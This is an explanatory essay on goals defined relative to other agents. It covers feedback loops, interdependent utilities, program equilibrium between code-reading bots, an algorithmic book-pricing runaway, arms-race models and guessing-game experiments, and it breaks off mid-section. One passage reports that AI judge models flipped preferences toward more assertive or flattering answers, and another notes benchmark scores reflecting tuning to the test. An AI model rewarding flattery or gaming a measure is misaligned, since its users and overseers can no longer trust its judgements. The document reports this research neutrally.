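# Goals defined relative to other agents: when they become unstable and what stabilises them

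## What it means to define a goal by what others do

A relative goal is one whose target depends on what other agents do, such as a price just below a rival's, more wins than an opponent, or a safety record no worse than the competition's. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Relative goals are common and mostly harmless, but they can have odd results when several agents define their goals relative to each other. For example, two neighbours might each set the thermostat one degree above the temperature of the other's room. If both rooms start at 20°C, the first neighbour goes to 21°C, the second to 22°C, the first to 23°C, and so on until the boilers reach their limit. This happens even though neither neighbour has made a mistake, because no pair of temperatures makes each room one degree warmer than the other. If one neighbour instead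 holds 20°C, the other settles at 21°C.

A *relative objective* is a goal that takes its target from other agents' behaviour, results or goals. The target of an *absolute objective* does not depend on what other agents do. Donella Meadows's *Thinking in Systems*, a primer on feedback, contrasts a thermostat set to 18°C, which has an absolute goal, with an arms race, in which each side takes its goal from the other side's arsenal.

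Other fields have their own terms for this distinction. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed programs by keeping the best performers of each generation, distinguish objective from subjective fitness. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) defines fitness as objective when the candidate alone determines it and subjective when it also depends on the other individuals in play. People who grade the output of language models distinguish absolute feedback, a score for one answer on a fixed scale, from relative feedback, a choice between answers.

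### The forms a relative objective can take

Write *x* for an agent's own result and *y* for the average result of the others.

| Form | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or mark up a level | *x* equal to *y*, or to *y* plus a margin | Match the rival's price |
| Maximise a difference | *x* − *y* as large as possible | Beat the average fund by the most money |
| Maximise a ratio | *x* / *y* as large as possible | Hold the most wealth per unit of average wealth |
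| Maximise rank | As few agents ahead as possible | Win the league |
| Act only if the other acts | Act when the other does, otherwise wait | Disarm if the enemy disarms |

An agent that copies a level can reach its target and stop, but an agent that maximises its difference from others, or its ratio to them, never finishes because a bigger lead is always better. Economists use both difference and ratio goals. In *Contracting theory with competitive interacting agents* (2016), employees care about their pay, the cost of their effort, and how far their own project outperforms the average of the others, with a "competition index" setting the weight of that last part. In *Optimal portfolio selection of many players under relative performance criteria* (2022), investors care about their own wealth divided by the average wealth of everyone, also with an adjustable weight.

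A goal can compare an agent with others by difference or by ratio, and the choice matters because the same event can affect the two measures differently. If an investor has 110 and rivals average 100, the difference is 10 and the ratio is 1.1. If a rising market then doubles everyone's money, the difference grows to 20 and the ratio stays at 1.1. If everyone instead receives a gift of 100, the difference stays at 10 and the ratio falls to 1.05. Neither event affects a *rank-based objective*, which counts only the order of finish, and neither would an increase in the investor's lead from 10 to 10,000.

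An agent that cannot affect the others' result, *y*, and faces no risk maximises *x* − *y* exactly as it would maximise its own result, *x*. The comparison changes its behaviour when it can lower *y*, when the others respond to what it does, or when uncertainty about outcomes makes it safer to hold whatever they hold.

Conditional action differs from the other kinds of relative goal because its reference is another agent's decision, not a quantity. *Thinking in Systems* recommends negotiated disarmament as a way out of an arms race. If each side will scrap weapons only when the other does, both rules are satisfied whether both sides disarm or neither does.

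### Drawing who refers to whom

Goals defined relative to other agents can be drawn as a diagram, with a dot for each agent and an arrow from each agent to whatever it takes as its reference. For example, three shops might sell the same kettle. Shop C matches B's price, B charges a pound less than A, and A charges cost plus 20%. The arrows run C → B → A → cost and stop there. If A's cost is £20, A charges £24 and the other two charge £23, so all three prices are determined even though two of the shops have relative objectives.

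If A drops the cost rule and matches C instead, the arrows run C → B → A → C. This is a *reference loop*, a chain of agents that returns to its start, with each agent taking the next as its reference. Prices fall by another pound each time round the loop, and no set of prices satisfies all three rules.

In the kettle example, cost was a *fixed reference*, a quantity that the agents cannot change by responding to one another. A fixed reference can still change for other reasons. The cost of a kettle may change every week with the price of steel, but the shops do not change it by reacting to each other's prices. The average price of kettles on the high street is not a fixed reference, even if it barely moves, because it is calculated from the shops' own prices. A *grounding check* is a test or rule that ties a relative objective to a fixed reference.

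A loop's *loop gain* is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small change. When one neighbour turns a room up by a degree, the other follows by a full degree, so the change comes back the same size and the gain is one. Two sellers who each charge 10% more than the other have a gain of 1.21, because a rise of £1 comes back as £1.21. If each neighbour matched only half of any change, the gain would be a quarter and the change would soon die away.

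### Why sensible designers use relative goals

The best-developed argument for defining a goal relative to others is that it helps separate effort from luck. An ice-cream seller's takings depend on effort and on the weather, and an employer who sees only the takings cannot tell the two apart. Comparing the seller with another on the same beach helps, because the weather affects both.

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) models two workers who each privately work or shirk, and then succeed or fail. For example, suppose a worker succeeds with probability 0.6 after working and 0.4 after shirking, while the colleague works. If their luck is independent, the colleague's result adds no information about the worker's effort, because "both succeed" is 1.5 times as likely when the worker has worked (0.36 against 0.24), and so is "the worker succeeds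 and the colleague fails" (0.24 against 0.16). Now suppose they share some luck, so that "both succeed" and "both fail" each become 0.1 more likely and each mixed result becomes 0.1 less likely. Joint success is then weaker evidence of effort (0.46 against 0.34, or 1.35 times as likely), while success when the colleague fails is much stronger evidence (0.14 against 0.06, or 2.3 times). An employer who pays a bonus only when the worker succeeds and the colleague fails can now get the same effort for less money. By the model's formulas, expected pay falls from 3 times the worker's cost of effort to 1.75 times.

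The argument depends on the luck being shared. If one worker's good luck tends to be the other's bad luck, the same model favours paying both for joint success. Holmström (1981) wrote in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that "Competition per se is worthless" and that comparison is useful only for the information it provides. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) still credits him with showing that a peer's output is useful insofar as it filters out common shocks. Regulators also rely on this idea. Fleckinger and colleagues give the example of Ofwat, the British water regulator, which uses statistical benchmarks across companies to set each one's price cap.

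A second reason is that sometimes nobody can write down an absolute goal. Much of modern AI uses *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error. At each step the program observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program's policy, which is how it chooses actions, to raise the total reward over time. For a simulated robot learning a backflip, it is unclear how to set the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the robot on it. The robot learned the backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

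Such comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choice between two clips of equal length, so Christiano and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by centring the rewards on zero. But people found comparisons easier to give than separate scores, at least in some domains. Comparisons are often more consistent as well. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people agreed almost perfectly when comparing captions and less well when rating them one at a time. AI judges can show the same pattern. In one test in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a judge needed about seven calls per answer to reach a given reliability with separate scores, against 1.6 with comparisons.

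A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and rewrote the one an AI judge preferred less to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately. Direct comparison also produced preferences between answers that followed their instructions equally well. The four judge models called a tie in at most 7.3% of these comparisons, but gave the two answers equal scores at least 84% of the time when scoring them separately.

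The last reason is that other agents can provide practice at the right level. A chess beginner who only plays a grandmaster loses every game, and a program in that position never receives a reward to learn from, as *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) points out. *Self-play*, which means training an agent against itself, its past versions or other agents in training, supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach simulated bodies to wrestle, block and tackle in very plain arenas, where the difficulty came from the opponents.

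*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) tests self-play in Big 2, a four-player card game in which the first player to run out of cards wins. Each loser gives up a point for every card they still hold, and the winner gains the total. The scores always add up to zero, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. A program trained by self-play won 43.5% of its games against three copies of a hand-written opponent, where an even share would be 25%. A program trained only against that opponent won 37.8%. These are single training runs on a small budget, so the gap deserves some caution. The hand-written opponent was also needed to reveal any progress, because four copies of one program each win a quarter of their games on average, however good the program becomes.

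The two studies differ on which opponents an agent should practise against. Bansal and colleagues found that when each agent trained only against its opponent's newest version, one gained an early lead and the other never caught up, so they mixed in older versions. Patwa found that practising against older versions gave slightly worse results, at 40.6%. One likely reason is that Patwa's program played all four seats itself, so there was no separate opponent that could fall behind.

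### Equilibrium, and five ways to miss it

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the rules that turn actions into new situations and rewards stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) stress in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this assumption fails once other agents adapt, and that the right model is then a game with several players whose policies change together.

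Two ideas from game theory describe where such a game might settle. A *best response* is an agent's best strategy given what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. The neighbours who each want to be a degree warmer than each other have no equilibrium until their boilers reach their limit. Neighbours who only want to match each other have many equilibria, since any shared temperature is one. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose at random and play each move a third of the time.

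When agents in a reference loop fail to reach a good resting point, the trouble takes one of five forms, sometimes several at once.

- *No defined goal*: the goals together pick out no outcome, as with the two thermostats.
- *Runaway*: movement in one direction grows with each round, as when two sellers each charge 10% more than the other.
- *Drift*: the common level wanders slowly because nothing in the loop determines it.
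- *Cycling*: each new strategy beats the last, but none is better overall, as when paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper and rock returns.
- *Wasted effort*: everyone works harder and nobody's position changes.

Whether these count as failures depends partly on who is judging. *Thinking in Systems* treats escalation as a trap when the race is in weapons or noise, and as a benefit when it is towards a cure for AIDS, though even good races are hard to stop. Fleckinger and colleagues describe relative pay as a prisoner's dilemma for two workers. Each does better by working hard whatever the other does, and both would be happier if neither worked hard, but their employer wants the effort.

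Cycling is harder to defend, and harder to notice from inside the system. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) built three simple number games to separate how well a player seems to be doing against current opponents from how well it does on an outside measure, and the two can diverge. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same hazard in self-play, where a program may lose the ability to beat its earlier versions while it still beats the current one.

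*Goodhart's law* describes a separate problem that often occurs in the same settings. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks, where scores increasingly reflect developers' tuning of their systems to the test. This can happen to a lone agent with an absolute objective, whereas the neighbours' rooms overheat even though their thermometers are perfectly accurate. In the cases that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews, optimising an imperfect measure harder keeps helping as long as extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure.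 When extreme errors are more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

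## When goals that refer to each other define nothing

Goals that refer to each other may not determine what anyone wants. Two friends choosing a restaurant might each want only what the other wants. Any restaurant is then consistent with both goals, and neither friend has a reason to suggest a particular one. If one friend wants Thai food regardless of what the other wants, then the other wants Thai food too.

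The friends' goals have too many consistent answers, while those of the two neighbours with thermostats have none. Both problems arise when people care about each other's happiness and when computer programs decide what to do by predicting each other.

### Caring about someone else's happiness

Suppose two people receive material payoffs, *u*₁ and *u*₂, such as money or food. Each also cares about how happy the other is overall. Their overall happiness, or utility, is then:

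*U*₁ = *u*₁ + *a*·*U*₂

*U*₂ = *u*₂ + *b*·*U*₁

The weight *a* is how much person 1 cares about person 2's utility, and *b* is the reverse. A positive weight means sympathy and a negative one means envy or spite. Economists call these *interdependent utilities*, because each appears in the formula for the other. Putting the second equation into the first gives *U*₁ = *u*₁ + *a*·*u*₂ + *ab*·*U*₁, and collecting the *U*₁ terms gives:

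*U*₁ = (*u*₁ + *a*·*u*₂) / (1 − *ab*)

The formula divides by zero when *ab* is 1, and it gives strange answers when *ab* is larger than that.

| Weights | *ab* | Person 1's utility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33*u*₁ + 0.67*u*₂ | Well defined |
| *a* = *b* = 1 | 1 | None, unless *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 0 | No solution in general |
| *a* = *b* = 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.8*u*₁ − 1.2*u*₂ | A person's own gain makes them less happy |
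| *a* = *b* = −1 | 1 | None, unless *u*₁ = *u*₂ | No solution in general |

Suppose each person's utility is their own payoff plus half of the other person's utility. Payoffs of 3 and 0 then produce utilities of 4 and 2. Person 1's payoff of 3 raises person 2's utility, which raises person 1's utility in turn, and each round trip adds a quarter of what the last one added. Person 1's utility is therefore 3 + 0.75 + 0.19 and so on, which sums to 4.

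With weights of one, each person's effect on the other doesn't shrink as it passes back and forth. If both payoffs are 1, each person has to be happier than the other by 1, which is impossible, as in the thermostat problem. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) takes this example from a 1983 paper by the economist David Pearce.

Weights above one are odder, because the equations do have a solution. *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison, 2011) gives the example of two people with payoffs of 1 who each add twice the other's utility to their own payoff. If they start from their payoffs and keep updating, their utilities go 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. Yet the equations have exactly one solution, in which both utilities are −1. The formula for an infinite geometric sum gives the same answer for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on, but the formula does not apply to that sum. Jamison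 therefore defines utility as the limit of repeated updating and rules out weights for which there is no limit.

The last row of the table describes two people who each want to be happier than the other. If their payoffs are 2 and 1, no pair of utilities satisfies both equations, because the first requires the utilities to add up to 2 and the second requires them to add up to 1. If their payoffs are equal, the two equations are the same, and infinitely many pairs satisfy them.

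This problem does not arise when each person wants a higher *material payoff* than the other. Their utilities are then *u*₁ − *u*₂ and *u*₂ − *u*₁, which are defined for any payoffs and equal 1 and −1 in the example. Two chess players who both want to win have well-defined goals, even though the goals conflict, but their goals may not be well defined if each wants to enjoy the evening more than the other does.

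The right version depends on who is being modelled. Jamison argues that someone who is glad that a friend is happy cares about the friend's utility, not just the friend's payoff, but that firms probably care about each other's profits and not about the feelings those profits cause. If so, the goals in most commercial rivalries are well defined, even if maximising a difference causes other problems.

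Milder envy of another's utility is also well defined. Jamison describes a type named after the Joneses, whose utility is a third of their own payoff minus two thirds of the other person's utility. When two people of this type meet, the product of the weights they place on each other's utility is only 4/9, so the equations have a sensible solution.

### The condition for larger groups

With more than two people, the weights form a table, or matrix, *A*. Each row lists how much one person cares about each of the others. The equations become *U* = *u* + *AU*, or (*I* − *A*)*U* = *u*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. These equations have exactly one solution when *I* − *A* has an inverse.

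As the case of *a* = *b* = 1.5 shows, the goals need both a single solution and repeated updating that leads to it. Updating leads there from every starting point exactly when the *spectral radius* of *A* is below one. The spectral radius is the largest factor by which each further step of passing feelings along can multiply them in the long run. For two people it is the square root of |*ab*|, because a round trip takes two steps, so the condition is that the loop gain *ab* lies between −1 and 1.

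Three envious people show why both requirements matter. Suppose each person's utility is a payoff of 1 minus the average utility of the other two. Unlike the two-person version, these equations have a single solution for any payoffs, and in this case everyone's utility is 0.5. But if all three utilities start at 1 and update together, they alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

A simpler test is to add up each person's weights on the others, ignoring signs. If every total is below one, the condition holds. It can also hold when the test fails, as with weights of 0.5 and 1.5, whose product is 0.75.

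Economists worked this out over several decades. Pearce studied mutual sympathy and limited how strongly one person's utility could affect another's, using a condition economists already used to check whether industries that supply each other can meet demand. Hori and Kanaya found related conditions in 1989. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999), Bergstrom analysed such systems with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. The adding-up test is the simplest case of this theory. He also extended the theory to infinitely many people, such as an endless family line in which each generation cares about the next.

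Ray and Vohra extend the requirement to formulas more complicated than weighted sums. They call a situation *coherent* if, for every set of actions, the utilities have exactly one solution, and updating each person's utility from the others' shrinks utilities that are large enough. Neither condition implies the other. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, large utilities shrink, but there are two solutions, with both people at 0 or both at 1. The equations therefore don't determine whether two people who love each other are happy or miserable together.

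Goals that refer to other people's goals are always coherent when utilities are bounded and the references don't form a loop. One can start with the utilities of people who care about nobody else, then work out the utilities of those who care about them, and so on.

The main theorem in *Games of Love and Hate* assumes that people affect one another only through their utilities, that small changes in one person's utility have small effects on others, and that the system stays coherent when some people's utilities are held fixed. Under these assumptions, every Nash equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. This is true whether people love one another, hate one another or feel any mixture of the two.

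The theorem fails without coherence. In an example that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom, Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy drinking up to one measure of whiskey but subtract twice the other's utility from their own. In the unique solution, each man's utility is minus a third of his own whiskey plus two thirds of his enemy's. Drinking therefore lowers a man's own utility, so both abstain and get zero, although each would get a third if they both drank a full measure.

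A prisoner's dilemma, such as the one between two workers on relative pay, has an equilibrium that is not Pareto optimal for the players. Ray and Vohra show that such a game can be rewritten as a game about caring for others' utilities, but only if coherence or continuity fails. They consider coherence a sensible assumption where people really do respond to each other's well-being, but a much stronger one where an ordinary game has been forced into that form.

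### Programs that predict each other

Agents can also refer to each other's decisions. Suppose two players each choose between taking £1 and giving the other player £3. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking is defecting and giving is cooperating. Each player is £1 better off defecting whatever the other does, but both get £3 if they cooperate and only £1 if they defect. Now suppose each player submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

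The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two copies form an equilibrium, because any change to one makes the other defect. But even a single extra space counts as a change. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

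A more natural program would run the other program and copy what it does. This works if the other program decides without looking at its opponent. If the other program is also a copier, neither finishes, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Like the friends choosing a restaurant, two copiers have more than one consistent answer, since both could cooperate or both could defect. If a copier meets a program that does the opposite of what it predicts the copier will do, there is no consistent answer.

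Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed the copier by adding a small amount of randomness. His program, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. When two of them meet, each run starts another until one program cooperates without running its opponent. Every program before it in the chain copies that result, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

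The chain has an average length *L*, counting the first program. The first program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same average length. So *L* = 1 + (1 − ε)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the chain has 10 runs on average.

A larger ε shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit. A program that always defects gets £1, plus another £3 whenever the FairBot cooperates without looking, for an average of £(1 + 3ε). Cooperating gets £3, so defecting earns no more as long as ε is at most 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives this limit. A small ε wastes time because it makes the chain longer. Filan raised this problem in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), and Oesterheld agreed but suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the repetition.

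### Why three programs are harder than two

With three players, the obvious extension is to cooperate immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the other players. Each run then starts 2 − 2ε more on average, so the expected total number of runs is 1 + (2 − 2ε) + (2 − 2ε)² + …, which equals 1/(2ε − 1) if ε is above one half and is infinite otherwise. When ε is 0.6, the programs run five times on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that when ε is 0.1, the chance that they ever finish is at most one in nine.

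Raising ε above one half may not help, because it makes defecting attractive. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma from the same work, each cooperator gives every player 1, including itself, while a defector keeps 2 for itself. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate. A player that always defects gets 2 + 2ε against two programs that each simulate both other players and defect if either one defects. No value of ε both deters this player, which requires ε to be at most one half, and keeps the expected running time finite, which requires ε to be above one half.

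An easy solution in that game is to simulate just one of the other players, chosen at random. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if ε is at most a third. But this relies on a punishment that affects every player. If the punishment has to target the guilty player, one simulation isn't enough, because a program seen defecting may be punishing someone else.

Cooper and colleagues' general repair has each program set the depth of its simulations in advance. All the programs can read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts without simulating the others. Otherwise it runs all the programs on the same list with some numbers removed from the start, so every simulated program has a lower count than the one that started it. The count can't fall below zero, so the process ends.

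The number of simulations still multiplies at every level, so for small ε the expected running time remains infinite. Most of the simulations are duplicates, though, with only one distinct run per player at each count. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected time becomes finite. With three players and ε at 0.1, the average count is 9, so about 27 distinct simulations are enough.

With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Without them, the programs cannot sustain some of these outcomes. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, who enforces 9 each. A pirate can use private random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. Each of the others may notice, but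 they do so independently, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The defector averages at least 10.6. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs relying on simulation can sustain full cooperation here. Their proof excludes programs that might punish by refusing to halt.

### Closing the loop with a proof

One objection is that the programs don't need randomness. A proof-based version, the *Löbian FairBot*, cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two of them cooperate with each other, though it might seem that they would get stuck, since each has to prove something about the other's search for a proof. Barasz and colleagues explain this result and credit Vladimir Slepnev with discovering it.

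The argument uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic about proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P. Here, P is the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. If there is a proof of P, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each program will then cooperate, so P will be true.
3. Both steps follow from the programs' code, so the system can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
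4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

There is no endless chain because a proof can establish what the other program's search would find without running it. Mutual defection looked just as consistent, but the programs cooperate because they search for proofs of cooperation. If each program instead cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other will defect, both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also solved the open problem of what happens when one program of each kind meet. The one that needs a proof of cooperation defects, and the other cooperates and is exploited.

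Proof-based programs can also cooperate with more kinds of partners than programs that look for exact copies of themselves, including versions of themselves written in other programming languages. Oesterheld showed that they also cooperate with ε-grounded FairBots, which are easy to reason about because they mostly copy their partner's action.

FairBot requires a harder computation and an opponent whose code it can read. No program can decide in general whether a proof exists, so a real FairBot must stop searching at some maximum proof length. Two of them still cooperate if that length is large enough, which Duclaux and colleagues have checked by computer in the proof language Lean. The guarantee against exploitation also depends on the proof system being sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

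A more practical difficulty, as Cooper and colleagues point out, is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Simulation avoids this difficulty because it only requires running the network. *Math for AI safety (2026)* notes that supporters of simulation also find it "less mind-bending".

One way to get readable opponents is to have a neural network write a short program that plays for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games (2025)* did this with language models, whose Python programs read each other's code before choosing a move. This helps only if the code that opponents read determines the moves. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do undetected, the pure-strategy equilibria lead only to outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect.

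## When mutual reference runs away

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by that evening the more expensive one cost $3,536,675.57.

Eisen kept watching from 8 to 18 April, according to the CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). He explained how the two sellers' programs worked in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three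 days. Eight more rounds took the $3.5 million copy to its peak of $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. If both programs had carried on as before, prices would have returned to their peak in about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. But profnath soon dropped out, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*. A week after the drop, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a third seller offered a better one for $197.67.

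Each rule made sense by itself. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He guessed that bordeebook owned no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, so it charged enough to cover the purchase and make a profit. If either seller had kept its price fixed, the other would have adjusted once and stopped. Both rules hold only when both prices are zero, and from any positive price the two programs move away from zero.

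### What the loop gain determines

The figure of 1.268 is the loop gain. Suppose that one trip round a loop turns a price *p* into *Gp* + *c*, where *G* is the loop gain and *c* is whatever the rules add regardless of anyone else's price, such as an allowance for cost. A price that reproduces itself satisfies *p*\* = *Gp*\* + *c*, which gives:

*p*\* = *c* / (1 − *G*)

If the price starts some distance from *p*\*, each round multiplies that distance by *G*. After *n* rounds the distance is *G*ⁿ times what it was at the start, which leaves these possibilities:

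| Loop gain | What happens |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | The price settles at *c* / (1 − *G*) |
| Above 1 | The price runs away from *c* / (1 − *G*) |
| Exactly 1, with *c* = 0 | Any price reproduces itself, so the rules leave the level undetermined |
| Exactly 1, with any other *c* | The price moves by *c* every round, without end |
| −1 or below | The price swings from side to side and never settles |

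The neighbours who each want to be a degree warmer than the other have a gain of exactly one and a *c* of two degrees. The gain is negative when agents do the opposite of others, such as planting less wheat when everyone else plants more.

A gain below one does not guarantee a sensible price. If both booksellers had undercut each other by the same 0.17%, the gain would have been 0.9966. But *c* would still have been zero, so both prices would have fallen towards zero, halving about every 204 rounds.

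### Arms races

The best-known model of a loop like this comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the model and what became of it. Two countries have arms levels *x* and *y*, which change over time as follows:

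d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of a country's existing arms discourages further spending, which Richardson called fatigue. The terms *g* and *h* represent grievances that would lead a country to arm even if the other had no arms.

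The first country stops adding arms when *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so each extra unit of *y* eventually adds *k*/*a* units to *x*. Each extra unit of *x* in turn adds *l*/*b* units to *y*. The loop gain is therefore *kl*/(*ab*), and the race settles when this is below one.

If both countries have a restraint of 2, a reaction of 1 and a grievance of 10, they settle at 10 units of arms each. If the reaction rises to 1.9, the race is still stable but settles at 100 each. If it rises to 2.1, arms grow without limit. The runaway can also go downwards. With a reaction of 2.1 and goodwill instead of grievance (*g* and *h* both −10), arms grow without limit if both countries start above 100 and shrink to nothing if both start below it.

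With more than two agents, the test for stability is the spectral radius of the table of responses, as it was for people who care about each other's happiness. For a single ring of agents, this test is equivalent to the loop-gain test. When several loops pass through one agent, their effects add up, so a group can run away even if every pair in it is stable. Smith notes this possibility for three countries. He also mentions that before 1914 Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which is an example of a goal defined relative to two other agents.

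Suppose each of those two navies wanted 60% as many ships as Britain. If Britain applied its rule to only one of them, the gain would be 0.6 and the race would die away. If Britain applies it to both and starts with 100 ships, each rival builds up to 60, so Britain builds up to 120. Each rival then builds up to 72, and Britain to 144. The gain is 1.2 and the spectral radius about 1.1, so the race runs away.

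The historical evidence for Richardson's equations is weak. He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its exponential growth as support. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are responding to a third. Smith concludes that spending records provide little evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like the best case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

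### Guessing games

Experiments can set the loop gain directly. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to pick a number from 0 to 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to *p* times the group's average. If everyone picks *p* times the last average, the next average is *p* times as large, so *p* is the loop gain. Each group played four rounds with the same *p*.

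When *p* is below one, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Nobody chose 0 in the first round, and the average guess was 27 with *p* at 1/2 and 37 with *p* at 2/3. The median guess then fell from round to round. By the fourth round, more than half of the guesses in the groups with *p* at 1/2 were below 1, though only three of the 48 people in those groups chose 0.

When *p* was 4/3, the guesses climbed instead, from a first-round average of 60. In the second round 16% of players chose 100, rising to 59% in the third and 68% in the fourth. Everyone choosing 0 is also an equilibrium in this version, but the players moved away from it. A few wrote that they had guessed low on purpose to bring the average back down.

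When *p* was below one, the most common guess in later rounds was near *p*² times the previous average, because many players expected the others to guess about *p* times that average and multiplied by *p* again. Thinking ahead like this speeds up the movement without changing its direction, as long as the gain is positive.

*Planar Beauty Contests* (Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko, 2019) tested the rule for systems with more than one gain. In the experiment, 160 students in groups of ten guessed two numbers between 0 and 100 in each of 15 rounds. The target for the first number depended on the group's average guess for it, and the target for the second depended on both averages. The game had four versions, all with an equilibrium at 90 and 20, which differed in how strongly the average guess for each number affected that number's target.

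| Gain on first number | Gain on second number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −1/2 | Guesses approached 90 and 20 |
| 2/3 | −3/2 | Guesses approached 90 and 20, and faster |
| 2/3 | 3/2 | The first approached 90, but the second climbed to 100 and stayed there |
| 3/2 | −3/2 | The first fell to about 0, and the second settled in the thirties |

The spectral radius in each version is the larger of the two gains, ignoring signs. It correctly predicts every row except the second, where a gain of −3/2 should have produced widening swings. Anufriev and colleagues found that a model in which people adapt gradually explains all four results.

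Gradual adaptation can stop swings, but it only slows a runaway. If people move only a fraction *s* of the way to the target each round, the gain changes from *G* to 1 − *s*(1 − *G*). When *G* is −1.5 and people move halfway, the new gain is −0.25, and the swings soon die out. When *G* is 1.5, the new gain is 1 + 0.5*s*, which is above one however small *s* is.

### Weighting the rule towards cost

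One way to repair the booksellers' loop is for each of them to put some weight *w* on a fixed cost and the remaining 1 − *w* on the old rule:

profnath's price = *w* × cost + (1 − *w*) × 0.9983 × bordeebook's price

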